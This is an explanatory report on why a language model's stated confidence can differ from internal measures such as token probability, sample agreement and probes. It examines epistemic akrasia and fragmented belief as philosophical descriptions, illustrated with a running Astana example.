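# Fragmented belief or epistemic akrasia: explaining mismatches between a language model's stated and internal confidence

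## What a confidence mismatch is, and the terms for describing it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can state how confident it is in an answer. Researchers can also estimate its confidence from the computations that produced the answer, and this estimate often differs from the stated confidence.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan. It answers "I'm not certain, but it may be Astana" and states 60%. Yet at the point of writing the city's name, it gave "Astana" a probability of 0.95. (The answer is right. Kazakhstan moved its capital there from Almaty in 1997, and the city bore the name Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022.)

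The hedge and the 60% are the model's stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence. The 0.95 is an internal confidence signal, a measure of confidence taken from the model's workings rather than its self-report. A confidence mismatch is a difference between the two for the same answer, here 0.35. A user who relies on the stated confidence will look the answer up, while a program that uses the probability will accept it.

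### How researchers measure confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. A researcher either asks the model for a number alongside its answer or infers the confidence from the answer's hedges, which then have to be converted to numbers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, score a hedge by the probability a reader would give the answer from its wording alone, using a second language model as the reader. Human readers take a hedge to mean a range more than a single value. When Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had ten English-speaking annotators mark the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases suggested, the average gap was 23 percentage points.

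Stated confidence measures only what a model's words convey, so it misses anything in the computation that doesn't show up in them. It also changes with how the model is asked for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and a bet worth +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

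For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering in the bet is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. The Astana model should therefore pass if it goes by its 60% and answer if it goes by its 0.95. The Qwen models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical responses, yet passed on the bet in about 27% of those cases. Perhaps models this small fail to apply the scoring rule, but whatever the reason, the stated number alone was a poor guide to whether they would answer.

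Researchers get the answer-token probability from the model's predictions. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is added to the text. Terranova and colleagues compare the probabilities of the option letters for multiple-choice questions and average over the answer's tokens for open questions.

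Token probability measures how strongly the model favours particular words at a given point in the text, without separating confidence in the wording from confidence in the claim. If the model had split its probability between "Astana" and "Nur-Sultan", two names for the same city, the figure would have dropped even if the model had no doubt about which city is the capital. Terranova and colleagues found that token probability was the best-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions, but they interpret it as a reflection of the text's fluency in open answers.

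Written-out reasoning also makes an answer's probability harder to interpret. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that after a chain of reasoning, the answer's tokens can get a high probability however poor the reasoning was. In Althoubi's experiments in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a high answer probability from one 8-billion-parameter model predicted a right answer when reasoning was switched off, but a wrong answer when it was switched on.

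A researcher can measure agreement across repeated samples without access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question ten times, for example, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. Nine answers of "Astana" and one of "Almaty" give a confidence of 0.9 in "Astana". Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic confidence this way, as 1 minus the share of samples that contradict the answer, so "Astana" and "I think it's Astana" count as agreeing. Although the count uses only outputs, it works as an internal confidence signal because it estimates the spread of answers the model would give and does not rely on the model's description of its own confidence.

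Agreement measures how stable an answer is, but not why it is stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for the extreme case, in which the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Such errors need not be rare. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 on hard science questions and found that when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Reasoning seems to make this worse. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on than when it was off.

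A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that is trained on a model's activations. These are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers run many questions through the model, record the activations, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the label. On a new question, the probe's only input is the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

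A probe measures the information that a simple predictor can extract from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Their probe scored a corrupted problem above a clean one more than 98% of the time, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

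A probe may also pick up the wording of a question instead of the model's confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. At the depth where the probes first became informative, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes on 9 of 11 sets of factual questions.

It is risky to speak of "the" internal confidence of a model, because different internal measures can give different results. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied several to the same reasoning texts. A token-probability measure tracked the assertiveness of the wording fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.63 over whole texts), but sample agreement hardly did (0.10). The difference between stated and internal confidence also depends on the choice of scale.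 Their token measure had no upper limit, so they divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. A mismatch of 0.35 is therefore always a gap between two particular measures, and a different internal measure might shrink or reverse it.

### The two directions

The Astana model hedges even though its internal confidence is high. A model can also claim certainty when its internal confidence is low. For example, a model asked for the birth year of a minor Kazakh poet might answer "1871" and state 95% confidence, yet give six different years across ten samples. Ghosh and colleagues call the first mismatch "Excessive Hedging" and the second "Performative Certainty". Neither label depends on whether the answer is true, so the second would still apply if the poet was born in 1871.

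Both directions occur in practice, though how often depends heavily on how they are measured. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that models without special instructions often gave highly decisive answers even when very uncertain. Training can also teach a model to sound doubtful without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's reasoning was less assertive than the ordinary model's (0.46 versus 0.80), but its token-based confidence was slightly higher (0.79 versus 0.74).

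### Calibration, discrimination and faithful report

Calibration, one of several separate qualities of a confidence signal, is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Calibration is usually scored by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence.

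Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

A faithful report states a level of confidence that matches the speaker's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Yona and colleagues score each answer's faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between the confidence its wording conveys and the internal confidence. The Astana answer scores 0.65.

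Take a model that answers ten geography questions, gets six right, and has an internal signal of 0.95 on every one. The scores depend on what it states:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 40% on the right answers, 30% on the wrong ones | 0.48 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 |

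A model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 60% confidence in every answer, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues use this example. If a model's internal confidence is always 95%, stating 95% every time is perfectly faithful. It is also badly overconfident if far fewer answers are right, because a faithful report repeats any error in the internal confidence. Measuring calibration and discrimination also requires many answers. We can't tell from the Astana answer alone whether 60% was well calibrated, but we can tell that it was unfaithful to the token probability.

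In real data too, the better-calibrated measure of confidence can be worse at discrimination. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for sample agreement. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Sample agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, and it had the better Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (0.147 against 0.171, where lower is better).

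### Three candidate descriptions

One possible description of the Astana model is epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify the belief. Philosophers attach further conditions to the term. On this description, the model is a single agent that believes the capital is Astana, and its hedge expresses a judgement that its evidence is too weak.

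Fragmentation is the view that one mind's beliefs are divided into parts, each available for some tasks and not others. On this view, the high confidence would guide the model when it names the city, and a separate, lower confidence would guide it when it rates the answer.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model has a single credence, or degree of belief, in Astana being the capital, and either the model misreports it as 60% or the measurement of 0.95 is wrong.

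### Belief as a working assumption

All three descriptions use the word "belief", and this report takes it as a working assumption that the word applies to language models. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find no consensus on whether such models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world, but they consider it inconclusive whether the models have stable dispositions to act, which belief also requires.

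Herrmann and Levinstein offer four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no representation in a language model meets them.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about facts the model would be expected to have learned, such as well-known capitals. Coherence requires its probabilities to be consistent with one another. If it assigns 0.95 to Astana being the capital of Kazakhstan, it should assign about 0.05 to Astana not being the capital, and rewording the claim should not change either probability. Coherence can be hard to achieve. An earlier team's probes had classified over 80% of common facts correctly, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

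Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as capitals and arithmetic. Use requires that the model draw on the representation in deciding what to write. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected from a change of belief. A representation can carry accurate information that has little bearing on the final answer, as the probe that Goel and colleagues trained suggests.

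Friedman and Duede object that the criteria may count states that are not beliefs. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer accepts a client's story, and a state of acceptance could also guide output and be coherent across subjects. They propose observing how the state changes when the evidence or the practical stakes change, which a probe alone cannot show.

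Uniformity also matters for choosing between the three descriptions. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A fragmented believer could look much like this. So the Astana model could fail the uniformity test and still have beliefs about Kazakhstan.

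## Akrasia as one agent believing against its own judgement

"Akrasia" is a Greek word for a lack of self-control. Philosophers since Plato have discussed people acting against their own judgement, such as by eating another chocolate after deciding it would be better to stop. Epistemic akrasia is believing something against one's own judgement. Philosophers have debated it mainly since 1983, when Amélie Rorty published "Akratic Believers".

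### The conditions for akrasia

The definition of epistemic akrasia in Agolli (2026), *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, requires a single subject to hold a belief while also believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief. Two people who disagree about the evidence for Astana are not akratic, and neither is someone who stops trusting the evidence and drops the belief too.

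Both beliefs must also concern the same claim, which can be hard to check. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) describes a castle visitor who sees a beautiful ship through a clear window. Later, the visitor sees the blurred shape of a ship through a clouded window and concludes that they ought not to believe that it is beautiful. Unknown to the visitor, it is the same ship. The two beliefs formally conflict, but there is nothing wrong with the visitor's thinking. A model could be in the same position if it was sure of a claim about "Astana", doubted its evidence for the same claim about "Nur-Sultan", and had not connected the two names.

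Some philosophers add conditions taken from akrasia in action. Campos (2020) describes two in *Disclaiming Epistemic Akrasia*. The judgement condition requires the person to recognise that the belief conflicts with their own judgement. This excludes hypocrites, who only seem to hold the judgement, and would also exclude a model that had learned to add "I'm not certain" as a courtesy without having any doubt. The control condition requires that the person could have avoided the belief, which excludes thermometers and smoke detectors.

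David Owens thinks that no belief can meet the control condition. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, he accepts that people's beliefs can diverge from their judgements about what it would be reasonable to believe, but denies that they form such beliefs freely and deliberately. If Owens is right, no human or machine is epistemically akratic in the full sense. Agolli's definition has no control condition, which makes it easier to apply to a model, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to form a belief freely.

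Hawthorne and colleagues also argue that akrasia need not be irrational. They imagine someone who reasonably trusts a philosopher's argument that no belief is rational. This person judges all their ordinary beliefs to be less than rational and keeps them anyway. So calling a model akratic would not by itself mean that its reasoning was faulty.

### How akrasia differs from contradiction

Akrasia resembles Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Owens separated the two in 2002 with pairs of sentences about whether a man called Jones is guilty, which Miranda (2022) quotes in *Epistemic Akrasia and Constraints on the Formation of Beliefs*. Here is one pair, adapted to the capital of Kazakhstan:

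- "I believe the capital is Astana, but I don't have enough evidence for that."
- "I believe the capital is Astana, but it isn't."

Someone who says the second sentence makes a claim about Kazakhstan and immediately withdraws it. Someone who says the first admits to a fault without contradicting themselves about Kazakhstan. This could easily happen to a person who has learned that their evidence is poor but can't shake the belief. Owens concludes that people might be in the first state even if nobody can be in the second.

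A model that writes "Astana" in one reply and "not Astana" in another has contradicted itself about Kazakhstan's capital, but that alone doesn't make it akratic, because akrasia requires the model to have a view about its own evidence.

Some philosophers think even the first state is impossible. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people's beliefs determine how the evidence looks to them, so nobody can see their own belief as defying the evidence. Campos replies that this would follow only if judgements about evidence always produced the matching belief, and cites an example from Alfred Mele that most people find easy to imagine. A mother called Wilma judges that there is very strong evidence that her twelve-year-old son is taking drugs, but still believes that he isn't.

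### A failure of the whole reasoner

Borgoni and Luthra (2017), in *Epistemic akrasia and the fallibility of critical reasoning*, explain akrasia as a failure of critical reasoning, in which a person concludes that they ought to believe something and comes to believe it because they appreciate that the conclusion requires it. As Miranda sets out the argument, people can follow a prescription only if they could also violate it. So anyone who can follow "I ought to believe this" can also fail to follow it, and someone who fails has the mismatch typical of akrasia. Borgoni and Luthra attribute the reasoning to the whole individual, who could remove the mismatch by reasoning better.

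This is a demanding standard for a model. To be akratic in Borgoni and Luthra's sense, it must sometimes withdraw an answer because it has judged the evidence too weak, but fail to do so in the case at hand. If its judgements about its evidence never affected its answers, it would be much like a thermometer with a faulty display, which shows the wrong temperature but has reached no conclusion that it fails to act on. The model must also be a single reasoner, which is open to dispute.

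Miranda objects that human fallibility does little to explain akrasia, because it leaves open what in a mind allows a belief to conflict with a judgement about it. Daniel Greco proposes that, in people, different belief-forming systems produce the belief and the judgement. For AI agents, Agolli looks for an explanation in what information each part of the agent can use.

### Why a model might be akratic

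A language model's training text probably contains many statements that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan, which are direct evidence for that answer. The text may also contain reports that language models make up facts, and developers can train a model further to admit that it might be wrong. These reports are higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the model's own reasoning or evidence is sound. A model with both kinds of evidence could have good grounds for its answer and good grounds for doubting it.

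A general warning that models make mistakes gives little reason to doubt something as well known as a capital city. The Astana model would have a better reason if it knew that Kazakhstan had moved its capital and then renamed the new one more than once, so texts from different years name the capital differently.

Agolli illustrates this kind of conflict with an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, without identifying a specific error. The warning is wrong, but the agent can't know that. The agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion is unjustified, but still believes that the function is exploitable.

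An agent that looks stubborn may have a reason to keep its belief. The process that keeps or drops its conclusions may use information that isn't available to its self-assessment, the part that judges whether those conclusions are justified. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received such a warning. Good reasoning produced 100 of them and bad reasoning produced 900. An internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 140, of which 95, or 68%, are sound. A self-assessment that has only the evaluator's record gives every conclusion a 10% chance of being sound, so it reasonably rejects all 1,000, including the 140 that the agent reasonably keeps because of the signal.

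No one knows whether any real model works like this. Agolli cites experiments in which probes detected a model's errors better than the model's own assessment did, and others in which the probability of an answer predicted whether a model would change its answer when contradicted. But these experiments were about whether answers were correct, while the evaluator's warning is about whether the reasoning was sound, and a lucky guess can be correct without sound reasoning. Agolli says no study has yet measured a signal for soundness. Nor has any study shown that, after a credible warning, such a signal guides a model's conclusions but is unavailable to its self-assessment.

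### Agolli's test for two attitudes

Prompting can easily make a model produce text that sounds akratic. The model may write that a function can be exploited and then, when asked about its evidence, write that its analysis doesn't justify the conclusion. Agolli argues that this alone is no reason to call the model akratic, since the two prompts may simply have produced different text.

Whether an agent has both the belief and the judgement against it depends on what each state does. According to Agolli, an agent that believes a claim uses it as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and acts on it. An agent with only a working hypothesis draws out its consequences to decide what to check next. The judgement that the belief is unjustified should affect how the agent qualifies its conclusion, whether it asks for verification, and how it replies when asked if the matter is settled. Suppose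 the Astana model has to arrange a delivery to Kazakhstan's foreign ministry. If it believes Astana is the capital, it will plan the route, costs and dates for a delivery to Astana. If it also judges that belief unjustified, it will ask someone to check the city before the package leaves.

Agolli also proposes a test of whether the two states have separate grounds. It uses a pattern called double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long treated as evidence that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms. The test has two parts:

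1. Researchers leave the evaluator's warning and record as they are and change the agent's internal signal. They could do this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The agent should become more or less willing to keep its conclusion, while its self-assessment stays the same.
2. Researchers leave the signal as it is and change the evaluator's record. The agent's self-assessment should change, but it should still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong.

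A version for the Astana model could replace the evaluator's record with information about the model's own record on capitals. If the answer and the doubt both came from a single credence, each intervention should affect both.

| Intervention | Two attitudes with separate grounds | One credence behind both |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the internal signal for "Astana" | The model relies on "Astana" less but rates its evidence as before | The model relies on "Astana" less and rates its evidence lower |
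| Tell the model that it has a poor record on capitals | The model rates its evidence lower but relies on "Astana" as before | The model rates its evidence lower and relies on "Astana" less |

Passing the test would be good evidence of two states, but it would not prove that they belong to one reasoner. The test is also in some tension with Borgoni and Luthra's account. If the two states were completely independent, the model's judgement could never correct its belief, and there would be no critical reasoning to fail. Agolli's wording is compatible with both the test and the account, because it requires the belief to survive the change in the evaluator's record only where the signal is strong. The best candidate for akrasia would be a model that, when it doubts its evidence, gives up weakly supported answers but keeps strongly supported ones.

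Models often abandon an answer when a user challenges it, but Agolli points out that this isn't akrasia, because the model has given up the belief. Researchers also need to distinguish a change in a model's self-assessment from a change in its reports. A model may learn to say that its conclusion is justified and still be able to find the mistake in it when asked in another way.

### What "60%" expresses

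The main objection to calling the Astana model akratic is that its "60%" expresses a credence of 0.6 that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan. To be akratic, the model would also need to believe that its evidence doesn't justify believing this. Agolli makes the more general point that a stated confidence need not express a judgement that believing is unwarranted. Without further evidence, we can conclude only that the stated 60% and the token probability of 0.95 are inconsistent.

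A verbal hedge doesn't help show akrasia either. Hawthorne and colleagues give the example of Sally, who believes that the train leaves at noon but isn't certain. This isn't odd, because she may think that her evidence justifies exactly the belief she has.

The "60%" might be the model's estimate of how strongly its evidence supports Astana. That would bring the case closer to akrasia, because the model's internal confidence would be higher than its own view of the evidence allows. But for its belief in Astana to be akratic, the model would also have to judge that 60% is too little to justify that belief. A belief can be justified without being certain, and if 60% is enough, the model's estimate supports its answer.

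A model could be akratic without any confidence mismatch. Suppose it states 95%, has an internal signal of 0.95, and adds, "I can't justify being this sure, given how often I mix up old and new names." If it means this, it reports its confidence faithfully but still believes against its own judgement. A confidence mismatch is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for akrasia, and researchers looking for akrasia have to ask the model about more than its confidence.

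A better question would be "Does the information you have justify believing that Astana is the capital?" An answer such as "No. I keep concluding that it's Astana, but someone with my information should suspend judgement" would show the second attitude. "It's probably Astana, but I could be wrong" would not. The researcher could then point out that the model has just planned a delivery to Astana. A model that meets Campos's judgement condition would acknowledge the conflict. If it replied that it had only been guessing, there would be less reason to think it had believed that Astana is the capital.

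The model should also be able to identify what is wrong with its evidence, and its judgement should respond to information on that point. If it attributes its doubt to confusion between old and new names, a long record of correct answers about renamed cities should reduce that doubt. If it repeats the same apology regardless, the apology is probably a habit of wording. Agolli's test would still be needed even if the replies were good, since a model can learn to talk fluently about its own fallibility.

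### Belief and credence as separate attitudes

The best reply to this objection is that a low credence can itself be part of an akratic state. Many philosophers think that belief and credence are fundamentally the same kind of attitude. On the credence-first view, to believe something is to have a high enough credence in it. On the belief-first view, to have a credence of 0.6 that Astana is the capital is to believe that there is a 60% probability that it is. Jackson and Tan, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, reject both views and argue that belief and credence are separate attitudes, and that one person can have both towards the same claim.

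Their main example is Taylor, who believes that her close friends and family think ill of her. Her only evidence is that they have been talking less lately, and she knows that her recent move to a new country to start a demanding job is a good explanation for this. She therefore has a low credence that they think ill of her, but she believes it anyway and knows that she shouldn't.

The belief-first view has trouble with Taylor because it gives her belief and her credence different contents. On this view, her belief is about her family and her credence is a belief about a probability. Jackson and Tan think it is more natural to say that she believes something and lacks confidence in it. They compare credence with desire. Most philosophers accept that wanting a promotion is a distinct attitude towards getting it, not a belief that getting it would be good. Similarly, the uncertainty in a credence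 could be part of the attitude rather than its content. Jackson and Tan admit that this won't persuade a committed belief-first philosopher, who can insist that Taylor has two beliefs.

On the credence-first view, Taylor's credence is below the threshold for belief, so she doesn't believe that her family thinks ill of her. But then she isn't akratic, and it is hard to see what is irrational about her, because her credence fits her evidence and she has no belief that conflicts with it. A defender could lower the threshold until her credence counted as a belief. The same attitude would then be both the irrational belief and her reason for thinking it irrational, and Jackson and Tan find it implausible that her attitude undermines itself.

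Another option is to say that Taylor has two credences in the same claim, such as 0.8 and 0.2. Jackson and Tan reply that philosophers have rarely discussed whether anyone can have two credences in one claim. They add that if beliefs are just credences, Taylor would then believe both that her family thinks ill of her and that it doesn't. She doesn't seem to hold contradictory beliefs like these.

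Belief can also diverge from credence in less emotional cases. Jackson and Tan borrow an example from Martin Smith in which a bus hits someone and a witness who is 85% reliable says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You then learn that only 5% of the buses in that part of town that day belonged to the company. The probability that the witness is right is therefore (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95), or about 23%. Smith thinks it is rational to keep believing the witness with a credence of 0.23. Jackson and Tan need only the weaker claim that people can do so.

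Someone who agreed with Smith would see nothing wrong with this combination, so it isn't yet akratic. Jackson and Tan therefore add a bridging belief that it is irrational to believe something without a sufficiently high credence in it. Taylor believes that her family thinks ill of her, has a low credence in this, and accepts that such a belief requires a high credence, so she is committed to judging that she shouldn't have the belief.

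### Whether the Astana model is like Taylor

On this account, the model's answer could express a belief and its 60% could express a separate credence. The objection that "60%" is not a claim about justification would then be much weaker, because the bridging belief would connect the number to a judgement about the belief.

The details of the example don't fit well, though, because Taylor thinks it unlikely that her family thinks ill of her, while the model's credence in Astana is above 0.5. A bridging belief would make the model akratic only if it required a credence above 0.6, and the model's output includes no such threshold. A lower credence in Astana, such as 0.2, would make a clearer case.

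It is also doubtful that the 0.95 measures an outright belief. The 0.95 is a matter of degree, so the model appears to have two credences in one claim, which is the description Jackson and Tan reject for Taylor. A dualist could answer that 0.95 measures how strongly the model is disposed to write "Astana", and that the belief underlies this disposition. But a quiz contestant can be strongly disposed to give an answer that is only their best guess. Owens holds that guessing, unlike believing, leaves room for akrasia, because people can guess for purposes other than getting that one question right. To show that the model believes its answer, a researcher would have to see it rely on the answer elsewhere, as in the delivery example.

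Jackson and Tan's case also rests partly on what it is like to be Taylor, who can't help regarding the claim as true. We can't apply that part of their case to a model without first settling whether there is anything it is like to be a model.

Their observation that belief can survive evidence that lowers credence does carry over. Researchers could adapt the bus case for a model by telling it that its answers about renamed capitals have been right only 23% of the time. If its stated confidence dropped to about 23% but it kept planning deliveries to Astana without checking, it would look much like Taylor, provided it also accepted the bridging belief. If it also stopped relying on Astana, a single credence would explain the result. The betting experiment by Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. The models often declined to bet on answers they had rated highly, whereas Taylor holds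 on to a claim she rates as unlikely.

A credence-first philosopher could also reply that Taylor's mind is fragmented, with a high credence guiding her in some situations and a low one in others. Jackson and Tan object that this makes her out to be too rational, because her two attitudes don't help her with two different goals and her paranoia makes her irrational. Their objection is weaker for the Astana model, which has no paranoia to explain and does have two tasks, naming the capital and rating its answer.

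## Fragmentation as beliefs stored and used separately

Accounts of fragmentation often begin with a mistake the philosopher David Lewis made about the town of Princeton. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, so the three could not all be true.

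Lewis says that he believed each claim but not their conjunction. His beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and he used different fragments in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He reasoned within a fragment but did not combine premises from different ones. When the fragments merged, he concluded instead that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest.

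Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), argues against the simpler view that Lewis had a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, because Lewis didn't act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across Nassau Street to show where north is when he is walking there, and along the track when he is on the train. Each gesture makes sense on the map he is using at the time. Egan borrows this image from Seth Yalcin, who compares belief to an atlas from which a person picks different maps for different journeys.

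Robert Stalnaker had made a similar point about action in *Inquiry* (1984). He suggested that everything a person does may be rational because a coherent picture of the world guides each action, even if no single picture guides them all.

### Information for one purpose and not another

A person's beliefs can be fragmented without contradicting each other. Egan's character Lucille hesitates and says she doesn't know when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. Both questions require the same fact, but no single credence in it explains both answers. A high credence would explain only her second answer, and a low one only her first.

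Perhaps Lucille only acquires the belief when she hears the name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, consider this reply for a similar character, Jack. He can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, Beatrice Ogden, but he can't give her name when he hears the number. If he acquires the belief only on hearing her name, something already in his mind must explain why he acquires it so easily. The obvious candidate is a memory that only some questions bring back. A full description of Jack must then still specify which information is available for which question.

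Elga and Rayo do this with an access table. Each row pairs a choice situation with the information available to the person in it. One row of Jack's table pairs "asked for an apartment number, given a name" with the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. The row for "asked for a name, given an apartment number" contains nothing relevant. Together with Jack's desires, the table predicts that he can deliver a letter addressed to her but can't greet her by name through her door.

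Another of their examples shows why the table has to mention tasks. A witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. The description "confused about the beard" fits both witnesses equally well, but their access tables differ.

The tasks can also overlap in time. Egan adapts a case from Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. Separate sets of beliefs about strategy guide his moves and his advice. Separate sets of beliefs could similarly guide a language model's answer and its rating of that answer when it names a city and rates its answer in the same reply.

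### An access table for the Astana model

The basic table lists the information available for each task. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) presents a later version in which each row contains a full set of credences, and the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value according to that row's credences.

Elga and Rayo introduce this version with a decision about whether to look something up. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and a note with the solution is lying nearby. Watson should clearly look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the solution to Moriarty's problem, so it implies that Watson has nothing to gain from looking. They avoid this by letting the credences for one task lack information available for another.

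A table for the Astana model can reuse the Qwen models' bet (+1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one). In the last row, the model must answer under the same scoring, but it can first look up the capital, which deducts 0.2 points.

| Task | Credence in Astana available for the task | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital | 0.95 | Writes "Astana" |
| Rating its confidence | 0.60 | States 60% |
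| Betting on its answer | 0.60 | Passes |
| Deciding whether to look the capital up | 0.95 | Answers without looking it up |

The first two credences are interpretations of the example's two confidence figures, and the other two are one possible way to complete the table. As before, a credence of 0.60 is too low for the bet. With a credence of 0.95, answering immediately is worth 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 points and looking the capital up is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.80, so the model answers without looking it up.

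No single credence would lead to both choices. A model that maximises its expected score declines the bet only if its credence is below about 0.67, and answers without looking the capital up only if its credence is above about 0.93. The opposite choices would not be evidence of fragmentation, because a model with a single credence of 0.8 would both take the bet and look the capital up. The first two rows are also inconclusive on their own, since a model with a single credence of 0.95 might just report it badly.

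Fragments can also respond differently to evidence. Egan points out that if every new fact updated every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be a mystery how a mind became fragmented. So a fragmented believer should sometimes learn something for one task only. If a user tells the Astana model that the city got its old name back in 2022, the model's stated confidence might rise to 90% while it keeps declining the bet. If one credence guided both tasks, the model should start accepting the bet too.

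A model with a table like this isn't necessarily badly designed. Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can limit the damage from unreliable ways of forming beliefs, because it stops the resulting beliefs from guiding everything a person does. A model that often gives wrong names a high probability will lose less if a more cautious credence guides its bets.

### Fragments as a modelling tool or as units of memory

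The rows of an access table need not correspond to parts of a mind. Elga and Rayo compare their tables to ordinary decision theory, which can assign someone a credence of 1/3 in rain without implying that their brain stores a sentence about rain with "1/3" attached. They see this neutrality as an advantage, because two creatures with completely different minds can then have the same information for the same task. Egan also recommends fragments as a modelling tool for cases where a single set of beliefs can't explain what someone does. He leaves it to theorists to decide whether the model must also match the mind's structure.

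In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) make the stronger claim that human memory really consists of separate data structures that can be accessed independently. People normally update one fragment at a time and automatically resolve contradictions within it, but contradictions between fragments can persist. A belief can also have copies in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to revise.

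Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence resembles the difference between naming a capital and rating the answer. In a study by Fazio and colleagues, people read the false statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Reading it made them more likely to believe it later, even if they could correctly name the skirt. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that such people have inconsistent beliefs. The ratings might instead be biased, since people tend to rate familiar sentences as truer.

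They also cite an experiment in which participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next retracted it. More than 90% of these participants later recalled the correction. Yet 90% of those who saw a correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, for example by attributing the toxic fumes to burning paint. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the original message and its correction were stored in different fragments, and that participants used the fragment containing the original message when answering questions about causes.

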